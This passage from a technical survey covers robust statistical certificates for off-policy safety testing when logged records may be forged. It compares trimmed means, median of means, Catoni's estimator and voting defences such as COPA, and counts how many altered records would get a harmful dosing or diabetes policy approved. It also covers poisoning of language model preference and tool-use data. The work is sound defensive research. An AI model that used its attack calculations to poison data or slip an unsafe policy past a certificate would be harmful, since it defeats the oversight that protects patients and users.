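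Waudby-Smith and colleagues do not consider altered records, and without a cap their bounds are easy to attack. For the unsafe diabetes policy with 1,500 records, suppose the weighted returns have a variance of 1. By the end of a typical log, the tester who bets against a value of 0.218 has lost almost all the money. But if the last record is forged with a weighted return of 10 million, it multiplies the remaining money by about 600,000, which brings it above the threshold of 20. An attacker therefore needs only one forged record, compared with 22 for the empirical Bernstein bound. Capping the weighted returns keeps a betting bound valid for the same reason as in the 2015 theorem, and it limits how much any one record can increase the tester's money.

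Another way to limit the effect of a large forged weight is to apply the weights to failures. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, certify policies that choose which language model answers a request. A policy passes if an upper bound on how often its cost exceeds a budget is low enough, for example at most 1%. This is again an empirical Bernstein bound with a known maximum weight. Capping the weights would be invalid here because it could hide failures. But a forged record that stays within the budget contributes zero, however large its weight.

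The same idea works in the dosing example if the tester weights the shortfall, 1 minus the return, and requires an upper bound on it to be low enough. With Hoeffding's inequality, the ceiling is still 4 and the width is unchanged. An attacker who can only add records now needs 368 instead of 75 to get the harmful policy approved, because each forgery only dilutes the genuine failures. An attacker who can replace records gains more by overwriting those failures, and needs 78 instead of 71. The method does not help with enormous ceilings, because the tester cannot cap the weights to recover power.

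Bourigault and Bourigault assume clean logs, so they do not report how many altered records their certificate can withstand. Unlike Ozisik and Thomas, they measure power. They simulate 2,000 logs of each size to find how many records a safe policy needs for a 90% chance of approval.

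## Trimmed means

A cap lowers large values but keeps them in the average, whereas a trimmed mean leaves them out. The classical version sorts the n values, drops the k smallest and the k largest, and averages the rest:

symmetric trimmed mean = (x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k),

where x₍₁₎ is the smallest value and x₍ₙ₎ the largest. With k = 0 this is the ordinary average, and with k just under n/2 it is the median. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, trace the proposal to a 1962 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wanted to estimate averages from data with outliers.

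A safety certificate needs protection only against estimates that are too high, and dropping the smallest values makes an estimate higher. A version that suits a lower bound drops only the k largest values and still divides by n:

one-sided trimmed mean = (x₍₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / n.

Dividing by n amounts to counting each dropped record as a zero, the worst value it could have had.

### Why one-sided trimming is safe

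Suppose an adversary has altered at most k of the n records, and no value is negative. At least n − k records are still genuine, so the sum of the n − k smallest values in the altered log is at most the sum of n − k genuine values. That sum is at most the total of the clean log, because the clean values left out are not negative. Dividing the first sum and the clean total by n shows that the one-sided trimmed mean is at most the clean mean.

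This holds for every log, so it doesn't matter how much the adversary knows. If the clean mean minus a fixed width, such as Hoeffding's, exceeds the policy's true value at most 5% of the time, the same is true of the trimmed mean minus that width. If the adversary adds records, the argument still works as long as the tester computes the width from the total number of records minus k.

When runs are scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, dropping k successes and dividing by n has the same effect as adding k to the failure count. One-sided trimming therefore extends the earlier repair from failure counts to graded returns.

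The tester has to choose k in advance, but only needs an upper limit on the number of altered records. Under random corruption with ε = 0.02, a log of 1,500 records contains at most 43 altered ones with 99% probability. A tester could set k = 43 and run the test at an error rate of 4%, which keeps the total error rate at 5%.

The proof does not cover a width computed from the data, such as the empirical Bernstein width. Suppose a policy fails in slightly more than 3.9% of runs, and an attacker can hide up to 50 failures among 1,500 runs. About 14% of clean logs contain at most 50 failures, and in those the attacker can make every run look like a success. The one-sided trimmed mean is then 1,450/1,500, or 0.9667. Hiding the failures also reduces the sample variance to zero, so the empirical Bernstein width is only 0.0057 and the lower bound is just above the true value of 0.9609. The bound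 is therefore wrong about 14% of the time instead of at most 5%.

### Trimming compared with subtracting the worst case

If no value can exceed a cap c, a simpler defence is to subtract kc/n from the average, because altering k records can raise the average by at most that much. Trimming subtracts the sum of the k largest values in the log, divided by n. This is never more than kc/n, and it is less whenever any of those k values is below c.

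In the dosing example with the good high dose, the ceiling is 4 but genuine high doses contribute only 2. With 1,500 records and Hoeffding's width, the lower bound is 0.314 and the required level is 0.26. Subtracting the worst case lowers the bound by 4/1,500 for each tolerated record, so the good policy passes on a typical log if the tester allows for up to 20 altered records. Trimming lowers it by only 2/1,500 per record, so the tester can allow for up to 40. If the tester has capped the weighted returns at 2, both methods lower the bound by the same amount, because the k largest values are all at the cap.

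Trimming makes it easier for an attacker to get the good policy refused. Without trimming, the attacker has to zero out 41 high-dose records, but if the tester trims 20 records, zeroing out 21 is enough.

Trimming removes whatever the k largest genuine records contributed to the estimate. With importance sampling, this loss can be very large. Suppose the evaluation policy always gives a dose that the behaviour policy gives once in 40 decisions. Records of that dose have a weight of 40, and all others have a weight of 0. A typical log of 1,500 records contains 37 or 38 records of this dose, so trimming the 38 largest usually reduces the estimate to zero or nearly zero.

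### Anderson's bound is one-sided trimming

Among the bounds that Thomas and colleagues compared on Mountain Car was Anderson's, published in 1969. With the values sorted as before and x₍₀₎ = 0, it is

lower bound = x₍ₙ₎ − Σ (x₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − x₍ᵢ₎) × min( 1, i/n + β ), with β = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1.

The bound comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of logged records at or below x is within β of the true probability for every value x. In the worst case this allows, a share β of the probability is at the top of the range in the log but at zero in the true distribution.

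To see the trimming, write x₍ₙ₎ as the sum of all the gaps x₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − x₍ᵢ₎. Each gap is then multiplied by 1 − i/n − β, or by 0 if that is negative. If nβ is a whole number m, adding up the gaps gives

lower bound = (x₍₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₘ₎) / n,

which is the one-sided trimmed mean with k = m. If nβ is not a whole number, the bound drops a fraction of one further record. With 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, nβ is 52.6, so the bound drops the 52 largest values and 60% of the next one. Thomas and colleagues describe the bound as depending on the largest observed value, but that value cancels out.

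Hoeffding's width equals the contribution of 47.4 records at the ceiling, whereas Anderson's bound removes 52.6 records at their actual values. A one-sided version of the inequality behind Anderson's bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which lowers 52.6 to 47.4. With that constant, Anderson's bound is never below Hoeffding's.

To keep the bound valid when k records are altered, the tester replaces β with β + k/n, which drops k more records. This works because altering k records changes the share of the log at or below any value by at most k/n. The corrected bound needs no ceiling or cap, and it keeps its error rate for any k alterations. It requires every genuine record to come from the same behaviour policy.

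The table applies these certificates to the dosing example with 1,500 records. The middle column gives the largest number of altered records the tester can allow for while the good policy still passes on a typical log. The last column gives how many records must then be replaced to get the harmful policy approved.

| Certificate | Altered records allowed for | Replacements needed for the harmful policy |
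|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, no allowance | 0 | 71 |
| Hoeffding, worst case subtracted | 20 | 92 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided trimming | 40 | 112 |
| Anderson with k/n added | 82 | 160 |
| Hoeffding, returns capped at 2, one-sided trimming | 87 | 185 |

The capped version does slightly better than Anderson's bound, but only because the tester knew in advance that genuine weighted returns would not exceed 2. In a task with very large weights and no cap, Anderson's bound without the correction withstands up to 52 replacements, while the empirical Bernstein bound withstands about 21.

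The Mountain Car results show how much this tolerance can lower the bound. For 100,000 trajectories, nβ is about 430. The average weighted return was 0.191 and Anderson's bound was 0.055, so the top 430 records, or 0.43% of the log, accounted for about 71% of the estimate. Their weighted returns averaged about 32, and no remaining record can exceed that average. Allowing for another 100 altered records would therefore lower the bound by at most 0.032, to no less than 0.023. A bound of 0.023 is well below the capped bound of 0.154, but the capped bound is not guaranteed to hold if records are altered.

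### Symmetric trimming can hide disasters

Suppose a policy succeeds in 980 of 1,000 runs, each scoring 1, and causes a disaster in the other 20, each scoring 0. A tester who wants to tolerate 20 altered records might trim the 20 highest and 20 lowest scores. That removes all 20 disasters and 20 successes, and the remaining 960 runs average 1, the same as for a perfect policy.

One-sided trimming gives 960/1,000, or 0.96. This allowance is right because an attacker who could alter 20 records might already have hidden 20 other disasters.

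With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's width of 0.039 happens to be larger than the error of 0.02. With a million runs and the same 2% trimmed from each end, the width is only 0.0012, so the lower bound would exceed the policy's true value of 0.98 in practically every log, even without an attack. Such a certificate therefore has a validity breakdown of zero.

A certificate that trims both ends must therefore subtract a bias term, and a step in Oliveira and colleagues' proofs gives its size. After k alterations, the i-th smallest value in the log is at most the (i + k)-th smallest value in the clean log. A symmetric trimmed mean that drops k values from each end is therefore at most the average of the n − 2k largest clean values. If no value is negative, this average is at most n/(n − 2k) times the clean mean. Subtracting a share 2k/n of the trimmed mean, which multiplies it by 1 − 2k/n, therefore ensures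 that it does not exceed the clean mean. In the disaster example, this lowers 1 to 0.96. In general, the result is never higher than the one-sided trimmed mean, which drops only the k largest values, so there is no reason to trim both ends when values cannot be negative.

The bias from symmetric trimming depends on the shape of the data. Ramsay and Spicker (2025), in *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean*, prove that if a fixed share is trimmed from both ends of exponentially distributed data, the trimmed mean does not converge to the true mean. If the true mean is 1 and the tester trims 5% from each end, the trimmed mean approaches about 0.89. This error is safe because the long tail is at the top, so trimming makes the policy look worse than it is. In a log with rare disasters, the long tail is at the bottom, and trimming makes the policy look better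 than it is.

Their simulations show the same dependence for a related estimator, which moves extreme values to a cut-off instead of dropping them and adds noise for privacy. With 1,000 observations, raising the parameter for expected contamination from 0 to 0.3 increased the mean squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0013 for normally distributed data and from 0.0012 to 0.059 for skewed data. For a contaminated normal distribution, it lowered the error from 4.0 to 0.15.

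*Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (Catão, Resende and Orenstein, 2025) treats trimming as one of many ways to give less weight to values far from a preliminary estimate, such as the median. The paper's estimators can have a classical breakdown point of 1/2. But in the disaster example the median is 1, and a rule designed for 2% corruption would give the disasters almost no weight, so its estimate would also be about 1.

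### The contamination theorem

The one-sided argument relies on a lower limit of zero. Oliveira and colleagues prove a guarantee for symmetric trimming that needs no such limit. An adversary may alter a share ε of the n records after seeing them all. The tester picks an error probability δ and trims

k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈ln(4/δ)⌉

records from each end, where the brackets round εn down and the logarithm up. With 1,500 records, δ = 0.05 and 49 altered records, this is 49 + 5 = 54. If k were smaller than the number of altered records, an adversary could push the trimmed mean as far as they liked.

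As long as the trimming does not use up too much of the log, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times the sum of two terms. If the clean values have standard deviation σ, the bound can be written as

error ≤ C × ( σ√ε + σ√( ln(4/δ) / n ) ).

The second term comes from random sampling and shrinks as the log grows. The first comes from the corruption and, for a fixed corrupted share, stays the same size however much data the tester collects. This corruption term is smaller if the data have lighter tails. In the full theorem, σ√ε becomes ν × ε^(1 − 1/p), where ν measures the spread using p-th powers of the deviations instead of squares. For large p, this is nearly proportional to ε. The theorem also covers data with infinite variance, for which both terms are larger.

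No estimator can improve on either term by more than a constant factor. But the theorem gives no numerical value for C, so a tester cannot use it to compute a lower bound. Oliveira and colleagues give a numerical error bound for clean data. With 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, trimming five values from each end keeps the error below about 1.05σ. A one-sided 95% interval based on the normal distribution would be only 0.042σ wide, but its coverage would not be guaranteed for every distribution with that σ. Oliveira and colleagues also prove that the trimmed mean's error bound comes close to the width of such normal intervals in large clean samples, under slightly stronger assumptions about the tails.

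The estimator was tested on t-distributions, which have heavy tails but are symmetric around zero. Trimming the six largest and six smallest of 1,000 values kept the estimate near zero, while rare large values threw off the ordinary average. The bias that matters for certificates cannot show up in symmetric data, because trimming both tails equally leaves the centre where it was.

### Lugosi and Mendelson's constants at 1,500 records

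A related estimator does come with explicit constants. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, split the log into two halves of N records each. They use the first half to choose a lower and an upper cut-off, with a share

ε = 8η + 12 ln(4/δ) / N

of its values beyond each one. Here η is the share of the whole log that an adversary may alter. In the second half, they move every value outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off and then average. Their theorem bounds the error by 10√ε × σ with probability at least 1 − δ.

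With 1,500 records, N is 750. Even without corruption, about 53 of the 750 values lie beyond each cut-off. Each altered record the tester wants to tolerate moves both cut-offs inwards by four places.

| Altered records allowed for | ε | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 2.65σ |
| 15 | 0.150 | 3.87σ |
| 49 | 0.331 | 5.76σ |
| 80 | 0.497 | 7.05σ |
| 81 | above 0.5 | none, because the cut-offs cross |

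In the dosing example, the weighted returns of the good policy have a standard deviation of 0.78. The guaranteed error without corruption is therefore about 2.1, while the policy clears the required level by only 0.18. The estimator works well here and would give about 0.44 on a typical log, but a certificate has to subtract the guaranteed error from that estimate, and the result is far below zero.

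More data would not help much, since the guaranteed error falls to 0.18 only at about 197,000 clean records. Even with an unlimited log, the tester could allow for at most one altered record in 15,000. One-sided trimming allowed for 40 in 1,500 in the same example because it uses the known ceiling and the fact that returns are not negative.

Even these constants are uncertain. Ramsay and Spicker find a mistake in the proof and give counterexamples to two of its intermediate steps. They correct the argument but state their own bound only up to an unspecified constant. The rate at which the error shrinks is therefore better established than the factor of 10.

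### Trimmed means in Q-learning

Despite its loose constants, this estimator underlies several recent algorithms that learn policies from corrupted data. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* applies it to Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. At every step, with probability ε, an adversary replaces the observed reward with any number. The algorithm stores the rewards observed for each pair of situation and action and estimates their mean with Lugosi and Mendelson's method. That method can still fail, though rarely, so the algorithm also rejects estimates outside a plausible range that narrows as data accumulate.

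After T steps, the error is of order 1/√T plus a corruption term of order √ε. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε in this setting. The corruption term grows if the behaviour policy rarely tries some action, but this lower bound does not.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) closes this gap by updating the estimates once per large batch instead of at every step. The adversary in this paper can also falsify the record of which situation followed an action. If the values are known to lie between fixed limits, the method uses those limits as the cut-offs, and the error from corruption becomes proportional to ε instead of √ε. At ε = 0.01, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. The linear dependence on ε matches the kc/n shift for capped returns.

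When no limits are known, they use a modified version of Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator that allows for a random number of corrupted records. This version needs even more data. With δ = 0.05, its cut-offs cross when any combination of situation and action has fewer than 1,543 records, even if none are corrupted. Its error bound also contains an unspecified constant.

When whole sources are corrupt instead of scattered records, the corruption term can vanish as each source provides more data. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study agents that each collect T steps of data in the same environment and send summaries to a server. A share ε of the agents may send arbitrary values, and the server combines the summaries with a trimmed mean. The error from corruption is of order ε/√T, which Maity and Mitra prove is nearly the best possible. As the honest agents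 collect more data, their summaries move closer together, so a false summary must be close to them to avoid being trimmed.

A hospital group testing a dosing policy could use the same idea if it suspected that a few hospitals' logs were unreliable. It would need enough hospitals to be able to trim some, and the hospitals with reliable logs would have to treat similar patients, because longer logs do not reduce real differences between hospitals.

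## Median of means

To compute a median of means, the tester splits the n records at random into K blocks of m records each, averages each block, and takes the median of the K averages. A bad record can distort only its own block's average. Trimming, by contrast, drops extreme records individually. With one block, the median of means is the ordinary average, and with n blocks it is the median of the individual records. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) traces the method to Nemirovsky and Yudin and to Alon, Matias and Szegedy.

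### One bad record, one bad block

A forged record with a weight of a million corrupts the mean of its own block but does not affect the others. An attacker who alters k records therefore corrupts at most k blocks, even after seeing the data and the split. For an odd number K of blocks, the median exceeds a level exactly when at least (K + 1)/2 of the block means do, a fact that *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) uses in its analysis. With more than 2k blocks, fewer than half are corrupted, so the attacker cannot push the median above the highest mean of an unaltered block.

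This guarantee is weak when K is only just above 2k, because the highest of many genuine block means can be far too high. Using more blocks widens the margin, but each block then holds fewer records, so its mean varies more. The mean of a block of m records has standard deviation σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single record.

For clean data, *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* gives a short proof that bounds the error of the median of means. The median can be more than a distance t from the true mean only if at least half the block means are. If each block mean is that far off with probability at most 1/4 and the K blocks are independent, this happens with probability at most e^(−K/8), which is below 5% for 24 or more blocks.

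The same argument covers altered records if we assume the attacker controls k blocks. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a genuine block mean exceeds the true mean by more than t with probability at most σ²/(σ² + mt²). If K is even and the median is the lower of the two middle values, the estimate exceeds the true mean by more than t only if at least K/2 + 1 − k genuine block means do. The tester chooses t so that the binomial probability of this is 5%. The table gives the results for 1,500 records, with block counts that keep the width close to its minimum.

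| Altered records allowed for (k) | Blocks | Records per block | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 75 | 0.22σ |
| 15 | 100 | 15 | 0.41σ |
| 49 | 250 | 6 | 0.69σ |
| 150 | 750 | 2 | 1.15σ |
| 600 | 1,500 | 1 | 3.2σ |

None of these widths depends on the ceiling b. For comparison, Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem guaranteed an error of 5.76σ with 49 altered records.

### De Juan and Mazuelas's block-count rule

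de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, analysed an adversary who sees the clean records and then changes a share α of them. Their general theorem bounds the error by the quantiles of a clean block mean. An attack moves the median by at most k places in the sorted list of block means, so the tester has to look only at quantiles within about k/K of the middle, plus an allowance for chance. The far tails of the distribution do not matter.

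To turn this into a bound for all distributions with finite variance, they set the number of blocks to

K = max( ⌈ln(2/δ) / (1/2 − 1/γ)²⌉, ⌈γαn⌉ ),

where γ is a constant above 2 and at most 2.5, and the brackets round up. If α is at most 0.4, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ C × σ × ( √( ln(2/δ) / n ) + √α ).

No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all such distributions. A companion theorem covers data with infinite variance, using the same block count and 40% limit.

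With 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, the largest permitted γ gives the fewest blocks. The first term is then 3.69/0.01, or 369 after rounding up, so there are 369 blocks of four records, with 24 records left over. The second term is larger only when the tester allows for 148 or more altered records. At the 40% limit it equals 1,500, so each block holds a single record and the estimate is the plain median.

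The constant C comes from the proof and is about 135 for γ = 2.5. The guaranteed error for 1,500 clean records is therefore 6.7σ, too large for any practical certificate. The bound is this large mostly because the last steps of the derivation are loose. Applying the quantile theorem directly to 369 blocks of four, with Chebyshev's inequality for the quantiles, gives 0.76σ for clean data and 0.92σ with 49 altered records. The binomial calculation behind the table gives slightly smaller bounds still, because it bounds only errors in the dangerous direction.

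An attacker must corrupt 185 of the 369 blocks to control their median completely. This takes 185 records, one per block, if the attacker knows the split. If the tester draws the split after the attack, some forged records land in the same block and the attacker needs about 240. Keeping the split secret helps, but de Juan and Mazuelas prove that it helps by at most a constant factor. In their lower bound, the attacker picks records at random and makes their values enormous, and with this block count the error is still of order σ√α with constant probability.

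That lower bound holds for every distribution with a finite third moment, including the normal distribution, so a tester who follows the rule gains nothing from well-behaved data. Corruption shifts the median by order σα√m, which favours small blocks, while skewness separates the median of a block mean from its true mean by order σ/m, which favours large ones. For data with light tails, the best block size is of order α^(−2/3), and the resulting error is still worse than a trimmed mean's. For symmetric data, the skewness effect disappears and small blocks are best.

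### Importance-weighted returns are too skewed

Importance-weighted returns are highly skewed. Suppose a weighted return is 100 with probability 0.002 and otherwise 0, so the policy's value is 0.2. With 100 blocks of 15 records, each block has about a 3% chance of containing a return of 100. Typically, about three block means are positive and the rest are zero, so their median is almost certainly 0.

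This certificate is hard to manipulate, since an attacker has to plant about 48 large returns in separate blocks to move the median. But no policy passes it, even one with the highest possible value. If the large return were 500 instead of 100, the policy would reach that value, which is 1, and the median would still be 0.

Larger blocks would fix this, but the estimate would then tolerate fewer altered records. A block needs at least 347 records to contain a large return more often than not. A log of 1,500 records has room for four such blocks, which is enough to tolerate only one altered record.

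The error is at least on the safe side, because the rare values are good ones. If the rare values are disasters, they drop out of the median, as they do from a symmetric trimmed mean. With a 2% disaster rate, for example, 92% of blocks of four contain no disasters.

### The width needs a variance from outside the log

In the dosing example with the good high dose, the weighted returns are less extreme, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Suppose the tester knows this figure. With 20 blocks of 75 records, a typical median is 0.44 and the width is 0.17, so the lower bound of 0.27 is above the required 0.26. This allows for three altered records, compared with 40 for one-sided trimming in the same example.

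In practice the tester does not know σ, and estimating it from the log does not work in general. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) starts from Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that, for any rule that turns data into a finite confidence interval, there is a distribution with finite variance for which the interval almost always misses the true mean. Good estimators of the mean exist for these distributions, but the tester cannot determine from the data how accurate the estimate is.

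This is because a few rare values can determine both the mean and the variance. In Hammouda and colleagues' construction, the rare values have total probability ln(1/δ)/n, so a log misses all of them with probability close to δ. The skewed example above fits this almost exactly. About 5% of logs with 1,500 records contain no return of 100, and those logs have zero sample variance.

They recover valid intervals by assuming a lower limit on how much of the variance comes from values of moderate size. This limit reduces the effective sample size, and they prove that the tester cannot learn this limit from the data. Their variance estimate is also a median over blocks, but it uses only on the order of ln(1/δ) blocks, which is about 3 for δ = 0.05, so a handful of altered records could control the estimate. Their guarantee covers clean data, where the unusual values are genuine.

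An attacker makes this problem worse. A typical log in the skewed example contains three large returns, and replacing them removes all visible variance. If the rare values are disasters, replacing them both makes the policy look better and narrows the confidence interval. The limit on the variance therefore has to come from something the attacker cannot edit.

With importance sampling, the tester can calculate an upper limit on σ from the two policies. In the dosing example, the average squared weight under the behaviour policy is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. Returns are at most 1, so σ is at most √3.25, or about 1.80, whatever the log contains. This limit is more than twice the true value. With it and 1,500 records, the good policy fails even if the tester allows for only one altered record.

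The limit becomes useless for longer tasks. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) notes that the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of successive decisions. Ten dosing decisions in a row would have an average squared weight of about 131,000, so σ could be as large as 363.

If returns are never negative, the policy's value can be bounded from below without a variance or a ceiling. By Markov's inequality, a block mean exceeds 1/q times the true mean with probability at most q. With 369 blocks and an allowance for 49 altered records, the binomial calculation gives q = 0.326, so the policy is worth at least 0.326 times the median, with 95% confidence. However, a policy needs a median of 0.67 to reach the diabetes simulation's required level of 0.218, and the factor stays below one half even with no allowance for altered records.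 The good dosing policy, with an estimate of 0.44, fails to reach its required level of 0.26.

### COPA: policies that vote

Splitting data into blocks also protects policy training. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides a set of logged trajectories into disjoint parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. One altered trajectory can corrupt only the policy trained on its part.

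If 40 of 50 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to drive on, the margin is 30. Each corrupted policy can move one vote from the leading action to another, which reduces the margin by two, so 14 corrupted policies cannot change the decision. To keep a change to one trajectory from affecting many parts, COPA assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents. Adding or removing one trajectory then leaves the others where they were. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different parts.

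Wu and colleagues tested COPA on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a driving simulator. They report that the largest tolerated number of changes was about 0.0002 of the trajectories for Freeway and 0.0001 for Breakout. With 50 voters, no decision can withstand more than about 25 changes, however many trajectories each voter was trained on. Twenty-five changes match both reported shares, which are small because the data sets were large, with 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout.

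With the simplest voting rule and the DQN learning algorithm, the average decision tolerated 16.8 changes in Freeway and 2.1 in Breakout, where the right move depends on the exact position of the ball. Pooling votes over several recent time steps raised the Freeway figure slightly and lowered the Breakout one.

More parts raise the maximum, but each policy then learns from less data. In Freeway, the average score fell only slightly, from 12.0 for one policy trained on all the data to 10.95 for a vote among 50 policies. In Breakout, it fell from 97.6 to 60.3, although scores varied so much from run to run that the size of the loss is uncertain.

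COPA certifies stability, meaning that the vote at a given state would be the same after any permitted change to the training data. It also certifies a lower limit on the total reward of an episode, which it finds by following every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. Neither is a statistical claim about safety. A policy that learned a dangerous action from clean data can still be stable. The reward limit assumes an environment without randomness and holds for a single starting point, so it has no error rate δ and does not cover the average patient or journey.

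### Successors to COPA

The computation needed for the reward search also grows quickly. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that COPA had to cut episodes from 2,000 steps to 400 in Freeway and from 600 to 75 in Breakout. The highest reward it could certify was 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout. The newer method replaces voting blocks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no small group of records can change the distribution of trained policies much.

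Its limit applies to the expected return, including in random environments. The tester runs the trained policies 500 times, computes a lower bound on their average return from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (the one behind Anderson's bound), and lowers it to account for the records an attacker may have altered. The result has an error rate of 0.001 and is much closer to a safety certificate than COPA is. But it requires clean test runs of the new policies, and it covers the average over the randomness of training, so an individual trained policy may fall short of it.

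The paper reports that 7.17% of the Freeway trajectories can be poisoned before the certified loss of performance reaches half, compared with 0.008% for COPA. For Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. Most of this gap comes from the size of the data sets. The new experiments used 976 Freeway trajectories and 3,648 Breakout trajectories, so the percentages amount to about 70 and 75 poisoned trajectories, compared with about 10 and 16 in COPA's much larger data sets. A five- to sevenfold increase is still substantial, but the highest noise level tested lowered DQN's average score from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385 to 268 in Breakout.

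Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to language models. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each, and let the 500 models vote on which tool to call. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid call. The maximum for 500 voters is 250, so the models were almost unanimous, but the vote chose the correct tool only 67% of the time. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

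Forcing a particular harmful answer is harder than just changing the answer. With 20 models trained on human preference data and nine altered examples, simple voting guaranteed that the first word or word fragment would stay the same for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. It ruled out a specified harmful first word or fragment for 26% to 55%. When an actual attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificate covers, voting cut the worst-case success rate from 49% to 6%. The guarantees therefore understate how well voting resists the attacks people have tried so far.

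### When altered data also train the policy

The block argument for a safety test assumes that the evaluation policy is fixed. If the tester trains the policy on the log used for the test, one altered record can change the policy, and with it the importance weight of every other record. That one alteration can then move all the block means, and using more blocks does not prevent this.

Seldonian algorithms avoid this by testing on a separate part of the log. Ozisik and Thomas argue that the 5% guarantee then holds even if the training data are corrupt. Their argument is correct if the attacker alters those data without having seen the test data. An adaptive attacker, who sees everything, can look for an unsafe policy that passes the test and then steer the training towards it. If the attacker can choose among 20 unsafe policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one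 passes in 64% of logs. The validity breakdown can then be a single training record, with no change to the test data. Policies trained on similar data usually pass or fail together, so the real danger is smaller, but the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

The simplest defence is to collect the test records after training has finished. Where that is impossible, voting limits which policies an attacker can produce. If the vote at every state is stable under k changes, an attacker limited to k changes can produce only one policy, and the original error rate applies again. COPA's results suggest that this stability is realistic for tasks like Freeway and much less so for tasks like Breakout.

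Median of means is awkward to use in the training half because the estimate jumps whenever a different block becomes the median, and a Seldonian algorithm has to search there for a candidate predicted to pass the test. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* cites these jumps as a reason gradient-based optimization may fail, and also notes the extra computation the blocks require. A tester can still search with a smooth estimate and keep the median for the final test, although some candidates will then look better in the search than in the test.

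## M-estimators and robust confidence sequences

An M-estimator limits the influence of each record separately, so it needs no blocks. The ordinary average is itself the solution of an equation, as *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) points out. It is the number θ for which

(x₁ − θ) + … + (xₙ − θ) = 0.

The average is the value at which the differences between the records and the estimate sum to zero, so each record influences the estimate in proportion to its distance from it. An M-estimator first applies a damping function to these differences, which reduces the influence of distant records.

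### Catoni's damping function

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, solves

ψ(λ(x₁ − θ)) + … + ψ(λ(xₙ − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

For small x, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so records much closer to the estimate than 1/λ keep nearly their full influence. Far beyond that distance, influence grows only logarithmically. The proof relies on the exact form of ψ, which ensures that e^ψ(x) is never more than 1 + x + x²/2. The expected value of e^ψ(x) therefore has an upper bound that depends only on the mean and variance of the data. Markov's inequality then gives an error bound for every distribution with finite variance.

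If the standard deviation is at most σ and the tester chooses λ to suit n and δ, the estimate exceeds the true mean by more than

width = σ × √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 2 ln(1/δ)) )

with probability at most δ. For 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.063σ. Under the same assumption, Cantelli's inequality gives the ordinary average a width of 0.113σ. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use that inequality to bound importance-sampling estimates.

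Catoni's bound holds for a family of damping functions, of which the one above is the widest. The narrowest levels off at ln 2 (about 0.69) for x ≥ 1 and at −ln 2 for x ≤ −1. The table shows the pull of one record when σ = 1 and there are 1,500 records. Pull is in the same units as the record's distance from the estimate, and dividing it by 1,500 gives the approximate shift in the estimate.

| Distance above the estimate | Pull, ordinary average | Pull, Catoni's widest function | Pull, bounded function |
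|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 121 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 340 | 11 |

Suppose the weighted returns in the diabetes simulation have σ = 1. To get the unsafe policy approved, an attacker has to raise the estimate by the margin of 0.073 plus the width of 0.063, which takes a total pull of about 205. With the widest function, one forged record with a weighted return of 15,000 is enough. With the bounded function, the attacker needs about 19 records, however large their weights. About nine of those are needed to overcome the width, whatever the length of the log.

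Catoni writes that his problem "should not be confused with robust statistics". In his method, 1/λ grows with the sample size because it is meant to control rare genuine values. A tester who expects forged records has to set 1/λ according to how many there might be.

### The 36% limit

Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Contamination* that a bounded damping function protects against an adversary who sees the whole log before altering up to 36% of its records.

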